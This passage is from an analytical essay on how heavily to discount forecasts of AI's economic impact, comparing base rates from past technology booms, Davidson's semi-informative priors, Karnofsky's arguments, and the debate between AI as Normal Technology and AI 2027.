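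He attributes the gap between publicity and results to incentives. Consultants, whose numbers had grown fivefold since 1970, sell advice about disruption. University press offices imply that products are close when researchers know they are decades away. Entrepreneurship programmes, which grew from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 in 2014, attract students with stories of opportunity. Technology websites need page views. If these groups would praise any new technology, that is a reason to ignore their praise, but not to expect the technology to fail.

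In *Blinded by the Hype* (2022), Vinsel and Funk argued that revenue is a better test of a technology than official statistics. The statistics may miss some of its benefits, but people who find it useful will buy it. By 2000, annual revenue in 2020 dollars had reached $446 billion for e-commerce, $315 billion for internet hardware and $282 billion for internet software. The equivalent figure for AI was $17 billion when they wrote, about the same as for virtual reality.

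The sales comparison counted against AI in 2022, so strong sales must count in its favour, because a fair test has to be able to raise an estimate as well as lower it. AI companies' revenue has since grown at a rate that *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* describes as bordering on unprecedented for companies of their size. Someone who accepted Vinsel and Funk's reasoning in 2022 should apply a smaller discount now, even if AI companies' losses and the productivity figures are still reasons for doubt.

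Vinsel and Funk also weaken the idea that hype is a sign of failure. They say dot-com hype, unlike the hype of the 2010s, accompanied fundamental technological advances.

Funk's wider pessimism also has a mixed record. He cites the economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen for the view that innovation has slowed. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors place both in a long line of people who worried that the great age of technological progress was over. Alvin Hansen set out a theory of lasting stagnation in 1939, before three decades of rapid growth. A forecaster who discounts bold predictions because similar ones have failed should discount predictions of stagnation too. Cowen has since signed the statement that AI may become radically more powerful.

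### Cegłowski on judging from the outside

Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) addresses a narrower claim, that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people and escapes their control. He asks the audience to imagine strangers in robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems irrefutable. The inside view is that they are right, while the outside view is that they are probably a cult, since they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski sees similar warning signs in people who fear superintelligence, such as astronomical stakes, urgency, a promise of immortality and a need for money. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) presented the talk to a new audience.

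His best argument draws on an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander would read a crank's version of history and believe it, then read the rebuttal and believe that. He concluded that he couldn't trust his own judgment of such arguments. For someone like this, feeling convinced has a likelihood ratio of about one, because false arguments produce the feeling as often as true ones. It then makes sense to stay with the prior, though someone who can find the errors in a technical argument has less reason to.

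Cegłowski's outside view differs from Kahneman and Lovallo's because he never counts how many past movements with these warning signs were wrong. Most apocalyptic sects were wrong, but he also gives an example of a strange claim that was true. He imagines explaining to an alchemist that two handfuls of a man-made metal can destroy a city, and remarks on how hard it would be to avoid sounding mystical.

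He says in the same talk that machine intelligence will affect the world "in profound ways" and change how the economy works, so he is a poor authority for a large discount on economic claims.

### How often people have overhyped AI

These arguments would be more persuasive if AI had repeatedly failed to meet the same expectation. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) investigated this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by reading several histories of the field and tracing well-known predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked only once, from 1956 to 1973.

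Some early researchers were far too optimistic about AI. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin explosively improving their own intelligence around 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

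Other famous examples are less reliable. Life magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine to match an ordinary person within eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) quotes that sentence but leaves out Simon's prediction, in the same passage, that people would keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

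The optimism was not universal either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, the largest group, 42%, thought human-level AI would take more than 50 years. Another 27% expected it within 20 years and 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and both of these groups were wrong.

The AI boom of the early 1980s was in *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task, rather than in human-level AI. Sales rose from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and one program saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. A search for forecasts of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992 found only three, all extrapolated from computing power. By 1984, researchers had coined the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues about excessive expectations.

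Hanson's list and Muehlhauser's share only one boom, that of the 1960s and early 1970s. Hanson counted booms in automation, so his longer list is the right one for claims about jobs. For claims about human-level AI, Muehlhauser's history leaves one clear failure. If we add half a success and half a failure to each count, three failures and no successes give a prior of 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%, while one failure and no successes give 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%.

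| Earlier booms counted | Prior | Discount on a 90% claim, likelihood ratio of 1 | Discount on a 90% claim, likelihood ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three failures | 12.5% | 86% | 67% |
| One failure | 25% | 72% | 44% |

After one failure and no successes, the 95% interval for the success rate extends up to about 85%, compared with 54% after three failures, so a single failed boom is compatible with almost any discount. A list of earlier attempts at human-level AI also can't include a success, because people would have stopped trying once one succeeded. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and until then anyone counting past attempts would have found only failures.

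Muehlhauser also looked at the early critics and was most impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report he judged largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus took the inside view, studying the methods of the day and explaining why they would fall short, so his objections to the programs of the 1960s don't automatically apply to programs that work differently.

### Sceptics in 2026

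Several recent sceptics also rely more on details of AI or the economy than on a base rate. Partridge (2026), in *Market for doom*, retells failed predictions about automation, including Jeremy Rifkin's in 1995, and explains that forecasters can see which jobs will disappear but not which new occupations will absorb the workers. New occupations will absorb workers displaced by AI only if people remain the better or cheaper choice for enough of the new work. TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026) reports that Hanke believes people will, because AI costs more than hiring humans. The economist Daron Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggests, in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), that AI companies may be building a distorted kind of intelligence instead of superintelligence.

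Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), also by a sceptic, acknowledges that neither side has persuaded the other and suggests that their starting beliefs are probably the cause. But a low starting belief doesn't justify a likelihood ratio of one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a way of checking that ratio.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a passage in which Aaronson imagines sending the news of a few weeks in 2026 back to his sceptical self of 2006. He asks whether he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a singularity, meaning runaway change driven by AI, and answers "yes, absolutely". If he is right, a sceptic in 2006 would not have expected such evidence in an ordinary boom, so its likelihood ratio is above one. However, he is judging his past standards from memory, and they may have been too low. Some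 AI researchers of the 1950s and 60s wrongly thought that a program capable of great chess would have captured the essence of human intelligence.

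## The case for discounting the speed and size of AI's effects

Some sceptics expect AI to succeed, as electricity and computing did, but think its promoters are wrong about the timing and size of its effects. On this view, the claim that AI will eventually transform the economy needs little or no discount, but the claim that it will do so by 2035 may need a very large one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's main economic and social effects to take decades, and they reject the idea that it will become an uncontrollable superintelligence. They describe this as the median outcome but give no probabilities. Their category of "normal" technology includes electricity and the internet, and Narayanan called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution" in a conference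 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

### Four stages between an invention and its effects

In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan divides the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages, using software as the example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
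| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliable models, and the work of fitting a model to a real task |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

The slowest stage largely determines the total time. If invention takes two years and the later stages take three, five and twenty, doubling the speed of invention shortens the total only from 30 years to 29. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints or more sceptical of it when there is a breakthrough. They think news about what AI can do is very weak evidence about its economic effects in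 the next few years, with a likelihood ratio close to one.

Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric generator and changed little else, which did not work. The benefits came once they sent power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. This reorganization also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan says this took 40 years. He thinks the same kind of reorganization for AI has hardly begun, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

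Hanson makes a similar argument in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology. During the dot-com boom, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian argued that old principles explained much of the new economy that many people said had made them obsolete. Other economists pointed out that steam, electricity and personal computers had taken decades to have a large effect, because firms had to reorganize their work and make other investments to use them. Hanson thinks these economists were basically right. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, also expects AI's productivity gains to arrive in small, cumulative steps.

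All these precedents succeeded, so they can show how long success takes but not how likely it is. There are also only a few of them, so the typical delay is uncertain.

A more recent forecast, about radiology, went wrong in the way this view predicts. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their number has grown.

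Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply the argument from slow adoption to the labour market but not to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for a large organization to change how it works. A forecaster who discounts a prediction of mass unemployment by 2030 because adoption is slow should therefore not automatically discount a prediction of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### Discounting for a deadline

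Turning this view into a discount takes two numbers: the probability that AI ever transforms the economy, and the probability that, if it does, it will do so before the deadline. Then

probability by the deadline = probability ever × share of those cases that arrive by the deadline.

If AI has an 80% chance of ever transforming the economy, and does so within ten years in a quarter of those cases, the chance of a transformation within ten years is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. A forecast of 80% within ten years would then need a 75% discount, even though 80% is the correct chance of it ever happening.

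Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will eventually be transformative, including a 20% chance that this happens within ten years. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 20 would include a transformation in the first decade and 60 would include one later. If the decade passes without one, 60 of the remaining 80 futures still lead to a transformation, so the chance falls only from 80% to 75%. A quiet decade would therefore be a poor reason to start heavily discounting the claim that AI will eventually matter a great deal.

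For a gradual effect, the second number is the share of the eventual effect that has arrived by the deadline. If AI will eventually raise output by 40% and a quarter of that comes within ten years, output will be 10% higher by then. A 25% chance of the full 40% within ten years gives the same expected increase but is a very different forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual effect, so on their view the chance of a complete transformation within ten years is well below 20%, even if a complete transformation is certain eventually.

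If AI does eventually prove transformative, the chance that this happens within ten years is hard to estimate. Narayanan said in 2026 that people will have fundamentally reorganized work "a couple of decades from now". If there is a 50% chance that the transformation arrives within 20 years, and the chance is the same every year, there is a 29% chance that it arrives within ten. If the 50% mark is instead 40 years, as long as the factories took, the ten-year chance is 16%. With an 80% chance that AI is ever transformative, these figures fall to 23% and 13%, respectively.

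### Why the effect may be small

In *Why Transformative Artificial Intelligence Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve* (2023), Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argue that the work AI improves least will limit economic growth. When a technology makes some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on the things that are still expensive, so making the cheap goods even cheaper matters less. They expect robotics, unwritten know-how and regulation to remain obstacles even if AI keeps improving quickly at other tasks.

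Software engineering is an example of such a bottleneck. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job. The rest is working out what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did all the coding and debugging instantly, engineers could spend all their time on the rest, but they would finish at most 50% more projects.

The same arithmetic applies to the whole economy. If AI did half of all work for free, but each unit of output still needed the same human labor for the other half, output could at most double. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, an extraordinary rate for a rich country but far from explosive. If AI did 90% of the work, output could rise tenfold, and if it did everything, this limit would disappear. A footnote in *heretical thoughts on ai by eli dourado* also says that people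 will be the bottleneck as long as automation is incomplete. The disagreement about the size of AI's effects is therefore mostly about whether there will still be essential work that only people can do.

Economists also estimate the size of the effect by adding up tasks. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu used the formula

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

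He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of US work, and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. With an average cost saving of a little over 14%, productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade, or 0.064 percentage points a year. A claim that AI will add ten percentage points to annual growth would have to be discounted by more than 99% to match that figure.

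This estimate is now best treated as a low case based on older evidence. The 23% came from research on computer vision, and the cost savings came from experiments with early language models. The estimate also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. If using AI were profitable for the full 20% of work and cut costs by 30%, the same formula would give a gain of 6%.

Cowen's more recent figure is close to that. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects AI to raise annual growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. After ten years, the economy would be 5% larger than without AI, and the discount on the ten-point claim would be 95%. This is a rough judgment from a keynote talk, and it concerns total output, not productivity alone. Cowen signed the statement on radically more powerful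 AI, so his discount on growth doesn't come from doubts about the technology.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents are the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. They replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that institutions making decisions about criminal risk or insurance mostly rely on decades-old statistical techniques. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that many doctors and lawyers already consult chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval, and that people can easily fit AI into their existing work because it is general and somewhat like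 a human assistant.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that having access to a technology is different from using it in ways that change how people work. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They concede that instant access has probably made AI spread slightly faster. This weakens the comparison with electricity a little, because factories could not get electricity instantly.

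The AI Futures Project's stronger argument is that most of the economy can adopt AI slowly without delaying the changes it predicts, because its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so they have no reason to wait decades before using AI for research. Electricity may also be the wrong precedent for a technology that speeds up research. Economists distinguish general-purpose technologies, such as the electric dynamo, from inventions that improve how other inventions are made, such as the microscope. AI could be both.

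The two groups also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers needed data from real roads, and safety limited how quickly they could collect it. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from AI's inefficient learning, and future systems may learn more efficiently. The comparison shows that learning to drive doesn't inherently require decades of data, but it doesn't show how soon AI will learn as efficiently as a teenager.

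If AI halved the length of every stage, developments that would have taken 20 years would take ten. In the worked example, again assuming the same chance every year, the share of cases arriving within ten years would rise from 25% to 44%. The probability of transformation by then would rise from 20% to 35%. The AI Futures Project expects a much greater acceleration. It wrote in 2025 that AI would probably start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years.

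In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan answered that "recursive self-improvement" could mean anything from automatically testing small changes to a model to replacing the creativity of the world's AI researchers. Neither would remove delays outside the laboratory. Clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of participants. That is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but a weaker reason to expect it in software or military planning, where a new system can be useful without such trials. Narayanan himself says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

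### What would settle the disagreement

Members of both groups spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none, and later published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it will remain a normal technology until *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use within the next decade.

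Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* group's median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than in April 2025. Both groups also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That expectation was too cautious for mathematics, where Narayanan mentioned the Erdős problems, a collection of open questions, as a possible exception to his view that AI is much less creative than people.

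Both groups expect the world to look much the same in early 2029, so ordinary growth and employment figures before then can give little reason to favor one view over the other. Narayanan is right that the economic evidence so far fits his framework, but it fits the *AI 2027* authors' view almost as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The *AI 2027* team offers no equally definite test in the joint statement, but it expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. If AI research were fully automated and progress continued at its old pace, that would be strong evidence against the team's view. A decade without strong AGI would be weaker evidence, because the team considers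 its arrival in that time only more likely than not. The team has already moved its predicted dates back, partly in response to events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A forecaster who is unsure between the two views should therefore give each a weight instead of imagining a future halfway between them. Suppose the forecaster gives 70% to the normal-technology view, under which transformation within ten years has a 2% chance, and 30% to the *AI 2027* view, under which it has a 60% chance. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 19.4%. That is almost the same as the 20% in the deadline example, but 18 of the 19.4 percentage points come from the possibility that the *AI 2027* view is right.

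## The case for little or no discount

A forecaster who gives the *AI 2027* view a weight of 30% already considers a rapid transformation a serious possibility. To many people, the idea sounds too wild to deserve even 3%. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had shared this reaction. He examined it in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) and concluded that it was reasonable at first but not justified after closer study.

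### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky forecast when AI would be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He also saw a 15–30% chance that this century would be the most important in history, because such AI could displace humans as the main force in world events and perhaps found a civilization that fills the galaxy.

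Karnofsky suggests that when people call a claim too wild, they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it very improbable. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, the obvious reply is that there may be millions of start-ups and almost none become Google. That reply is a prior, and it puts the burden of proof on the founder to show what makes her company different. Karnofsky collected the priors that make transformative AI look wild and asked how heavy a burden each one imposes.

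The heaviest discount comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answers that the present century is not a random draw. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the very first humans, and it would be reasonable to give a 10% chance that a lasting galactic civilization begins within the next 100 centuries, or 1 in 1,000 per century. Raising that to 15–30% would still take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 176 to 428.

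Karnofsky points to other signs that the period is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Whether or not these signs add up to a ratio that high, most claims about transformative AI don't require one. AI could have effects as large as those of the industrial revolution without making this century more important than every other.

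Economic growth supplies another prior. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, while the AI that Karnofsky describes could raise growth to 100% a year or more. This makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But he notes that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history as a whole, and that a model by David Roodman, also for Open Philanthropy, extends this trend to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman warned readers not to take the dates literally, since his model can't fully accommodate a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. The model is still a good reason not to assume that growth must stay steady, though it is weak evidence that explosive growth will come by those dates.

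On the objection that people have always overhyped AI, Karnofsky relies on Muehlhauser's finding that hype about human-level AI peaked only once.

That leaves the many people, past and present, who have said that their own cause is hugely important. Most of them must be wrong. Karnofsky doesn't calculate a prior from their record. He leaves readers to judge whether the case for AI has better arguments, or more trustworthy people behind it, than other causes do. This is his weakest answer, because Cegłowski's complaint was that people are bad at judging such arguments. Karnofsky also objects that a rule of rejecting every claim of this kind would mislead anyone who did live in the most important century. That is true, but a rule that fails in one century out of thousands is still very accurate. His objection is a better reason to investigate the claim, given what is at stake, than to raise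 its probability.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

One of the priors on Karnofsky's list comes from a long calculation by Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) describes a hypothetical person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what chance of AGI this person should have given in 2021. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

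He starts from the *sunrise problem*, posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in which all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace's rule puts the chance that it will rise tomorrow at (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. At the end of 2020, the record for AGI was 64 years of failure, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

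Davidson considers 20% too high. With no record at all, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have predicted AGI within a year with a probability of 50%, and within ten years with a probability of 91%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. He therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower *first-trial probability*, which can be written as 1/k. If he keeps one imaginary success, the chance of AGI in the next m years, after n years of failure, is

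m ÷ (k − 1 + n + m).

His central choice is 1/300, which gives 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, by 2036.

Davidson arrived at 1/300 by comparing AGI with several groups of cases, though he regards all the comparisons as weak. The most relevant group is technology that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 such achievements, which took a median of 75 years, and derives a cautious figure of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The cautious figure allows for the list containing only successes. Technologies that transformed work and society suggest a figure below 1/130, and famous mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170. Davidson also argues that anything much above 1/100 is too high, because the same method, applied to everything else that scientists are trying to build, would predict an implausible number of transformative inventions every decade.

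A second version of the model counts each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a trial, because counting calendar years gives 1957, when the field was tiny, the same weight as 2020. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for US research as a whole, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 160, the next 16 years become 40, and the chance by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

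In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the maximum computing power used to develop a single AI system. That maximum was rising very quickly because computing was becoming cheaper and companies were spending more on it. Davidson based the first-trial probability partly on estimates of how much computation a child's brain performs while growing up and how much all animal nervous systems performed during evolution. He concedes that this strays from the outside view. The central estimate for 2036 is 15%.

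He combined the three versions by giving each a starting weight of 30% and giving the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions in which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible produced chances from 1% to 18%. The table compares his central estimates with Karnofsky's forecasts from the same year. The last column shows how strong the remaining evidence would have to be to justify Karnofsky's figure.

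| Deadline | Karnofsky's forecast | Davidson's prior (range) | Discount | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | more than 10% | 8% (1–18%) | 20% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | about 50% | 13% (3–25%) | 74% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | about 67% | 20% (5–35%) | 70% | 8 |

Karnofsky says Davidson's figures are lower than his own, "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036, but for the later dates they are less than a third of his. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because AI might transform science without meeting the full definition of AGI. Even so, Davidson's prior alone would discount Karnofsky's forecast for 2060 by about as much as some sceptics would. Karnofsky avoids that discount only if the evidence about AI itself is roughly seven times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. That is demanding, but far less so than the ratio of 711 needed to justify a 90% claim from a prior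 of 1.25%.

### How much the inputs matter

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start date of 1956, the chance by 2036 is 4.2%. People were arguably trying to automate their work long before then, and an earlier start lowers the estimate to 2.3% for 1650 and 0.2% for 5000 BC. These lower figures treat a year of the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the estimate for 5000 BC rises to about 3%. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%.

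The other choices affect the estimate more. Switching from years to computing power more than triples the central estimate, and adding a high first-trial probability and a late start brings it to 28%. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 lowers the calendar-year estimate to 0.5%. In this model, 64 years of failure alone can't justify a chance far below 5%. A figure that low also requires assuming that, before anyone had tried, AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

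A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, and called the method useless. Nobody can observe the chance that AI researchers would have succeeded in 1956, but a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century, which people can at least debate.

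The model takes no account of what remains to be done, which is harder to defend. Davidson calculates that if AGI still requires three independent breakthroughs, each of which researchers have sought since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 1%, even with Laplace's generous 50% for each first trial. He considers independence an aggressive assumption, since progress on one problem often helps with another. He is probably right, but the example shows that a little knowledge of the details can greatly change the estimate from a prior of this kind, in either direction.

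The method also lacks a track record. Davidson suggests two tests for future research. One is to collect ambitious predictions about technology from about 1850 to 1920 and count how many came true, which would give the realization rate that existing counts of technologies don't provide. The other is to check how his model would have handled what people in 1920 expected of their century. Until someone runs these tests, his 8% is a carefully reasoned opinion, with no evidence that similar opinions have been accurate.

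### What has happened to the inputs since 2021

Davidson's figures describe what it was reasonable to think in 2021. He also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. That is too high to dismiss, but it still makes AGI by 2036 very unlikely. A forecast of 10% by 2036 must either be discounted by 54% to match this prior or be supported by evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3. For a forecast of 90%, the discount is 95% and the ratio is about 187.

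The 4.6% depends on spending growing as Davidson expected, and spending has grown faster. His cautious scenario had the most expensive training run costing $100 million by 2036, and his central one had it costing $1 billion. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, puts the industry's investment in AI infrastructure at around $240 billion in 2024.

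Faster spending could raise or lower the chance of AGI by 2036. It brings forward trials that Davidson expected in the 2030s, but those already run without producing AGI count as failures. The net effect depends on how much further computing power can grow in the next ten years.

### Technology that can invent

Another argument for a small discount depends entirely on what AI is or might become, whereas Davidson's model uses almost no information about that. Electricity let factories do more with the same workers, but people still had to invent every machine that ran on it, so the supply of inventive people limited how fast technology improved. For most of history that supply grew with the economy, because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the last two centuries people in rich countries have had fewer children, which weakened this feedback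 loop. AI that could do the work of invention would restore it, because companies can build computers much faster than the number of human inventors can grow.

If this is right, the record of earlier inventions is a poor guide to what such AI would do. It remains a reasonable guide to whether anyone will build it. The two questions can be separated:

probability of transformation = probability that AI can invent × probability that AI which can invent transforms society.

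Davidson's 13% by 2060 can serve as a rough value for the first factor. A forecaster who used the 14% rate for historic inventions as the second factor would get less than 2%. Someone who accepts the argument about invention might put the second factor at 80% and get about 10%. The argument can therefore raise the estimate a lot, but not above 13%, because it gives no reason to think that AI will be able to invent.

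CFG uses a version of this argument to answer people who say they have seen hype cycles before. In its guide, CFG grants that virtual reality, the blockchain and the metaverse all fell short of their promoters' promises, then lists ways in which AI differs. AI produces ideas instead of just storing or transmitting them, and it can help improve AI. The same model can move from legal briefs to 3D images with little redesign, and people can use it on devices they already own. CFG concludes that policymakers should take seriously the possibility of a transformation within years rather than decades.

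Of these differences, only AI's ability to improve AI suggests a faster transformation than electricity brought. Easy distribution does little to separate AI from the failures CFG wants to distinguish it from, since digital tokens and the metaverse also reached people through existing networks. Adaptability is better evidence, because few of those products had many uses, but it mainly suggests that AI is a general-purpose technology, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept.

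Some traditional technologies have accelerated their own development, although CFG says they don't. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Those loops sped up progress without making it explosive, because people still did the inventing. CFG's evidence on AI, which runs to early 2025, is similarly mixed. Google reported that AI helped write more than a quarter of its code, and AI models outperformed human researchers on AI development tasks that took less than two hours, but they could not yet design better AI systems on their own. AI has since taken on much more of this work, but as long as some essential part still needs people, the supply of people will limit the pace, as it did for steam engines and computers.

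Every boom has also had its reasons for being different, and the reason given here, that AI will help to improve AI, is not new. I. J. Good relied on it in 1962 when he forecast self-improving machines, and his forecast failed. That failure is evidence against any date for self-improving AI that rests on how persuasive the idea is, because the idea was just as persuasive in 1962. It is much weaker evidence against a forecast based on the share of AI research that machines now do, because that share was practically zero in Good's day.

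## Which past cases AI should be compared with

The three positions on the discount rely on different past cases. People who favour a large discount compare AI with technologies that disappointed and with earlier AI booms. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity. People who see little need for a discount compare it with the industrial revolution, or deny that any comparison fits. AI has something in common with all of these cases, so a forecaster has to choose which ones to compare it with.

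Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn described it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem also arises for people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only ten paid to enter. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the Scouts. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class doesn't help, because that class contains only Alfred.

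The numbers in this version happen to determine the answer. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11 people unless someone belongs to both groups. Only Alfred does, so he must have paid. If 12 people had paid, the three percentages would be almost the same, but we couldn't tell whether Alfred was one of them. We can use the rules of probability to calculate with a rate, but not to choose which rate to start from.

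### Five candidate classes

The table compares the classes that come up most often in arguments about AI. The percentages are chances of change on the scale of the industrial revolution. For classes with only a few cases, they are calculated after adding half a success and half a failure to the counts, which is the usual adjustment.

| Class | Cases | What it implies for AI | What it leaves out |
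|---|---|---|---|
| All heralded technologies | Hundreds, mostly unscored | A low chance; Freitas-Groff's rates for inventions run from 1.25% to 17.8% | Whatever sets AI apart from 3D printing |
| Computing technologies | Three: personal computers, the internet, mobile devices | Wide use, but only a 12.5% chance of transformation | Computing products that failed |
| General-purpose technologies | Three: steam, electricity, information technology | 37.5% or 62.5%, after decades | Technologies that only looked general-purpose |
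| Earlier AI booms | One to three | 12.5% to 25% | Any success, since one would have ended the list |
| Changes in the world's growth rate | Four | An enormous effect if AI causes the next one | Every technology that left growth unchanged |

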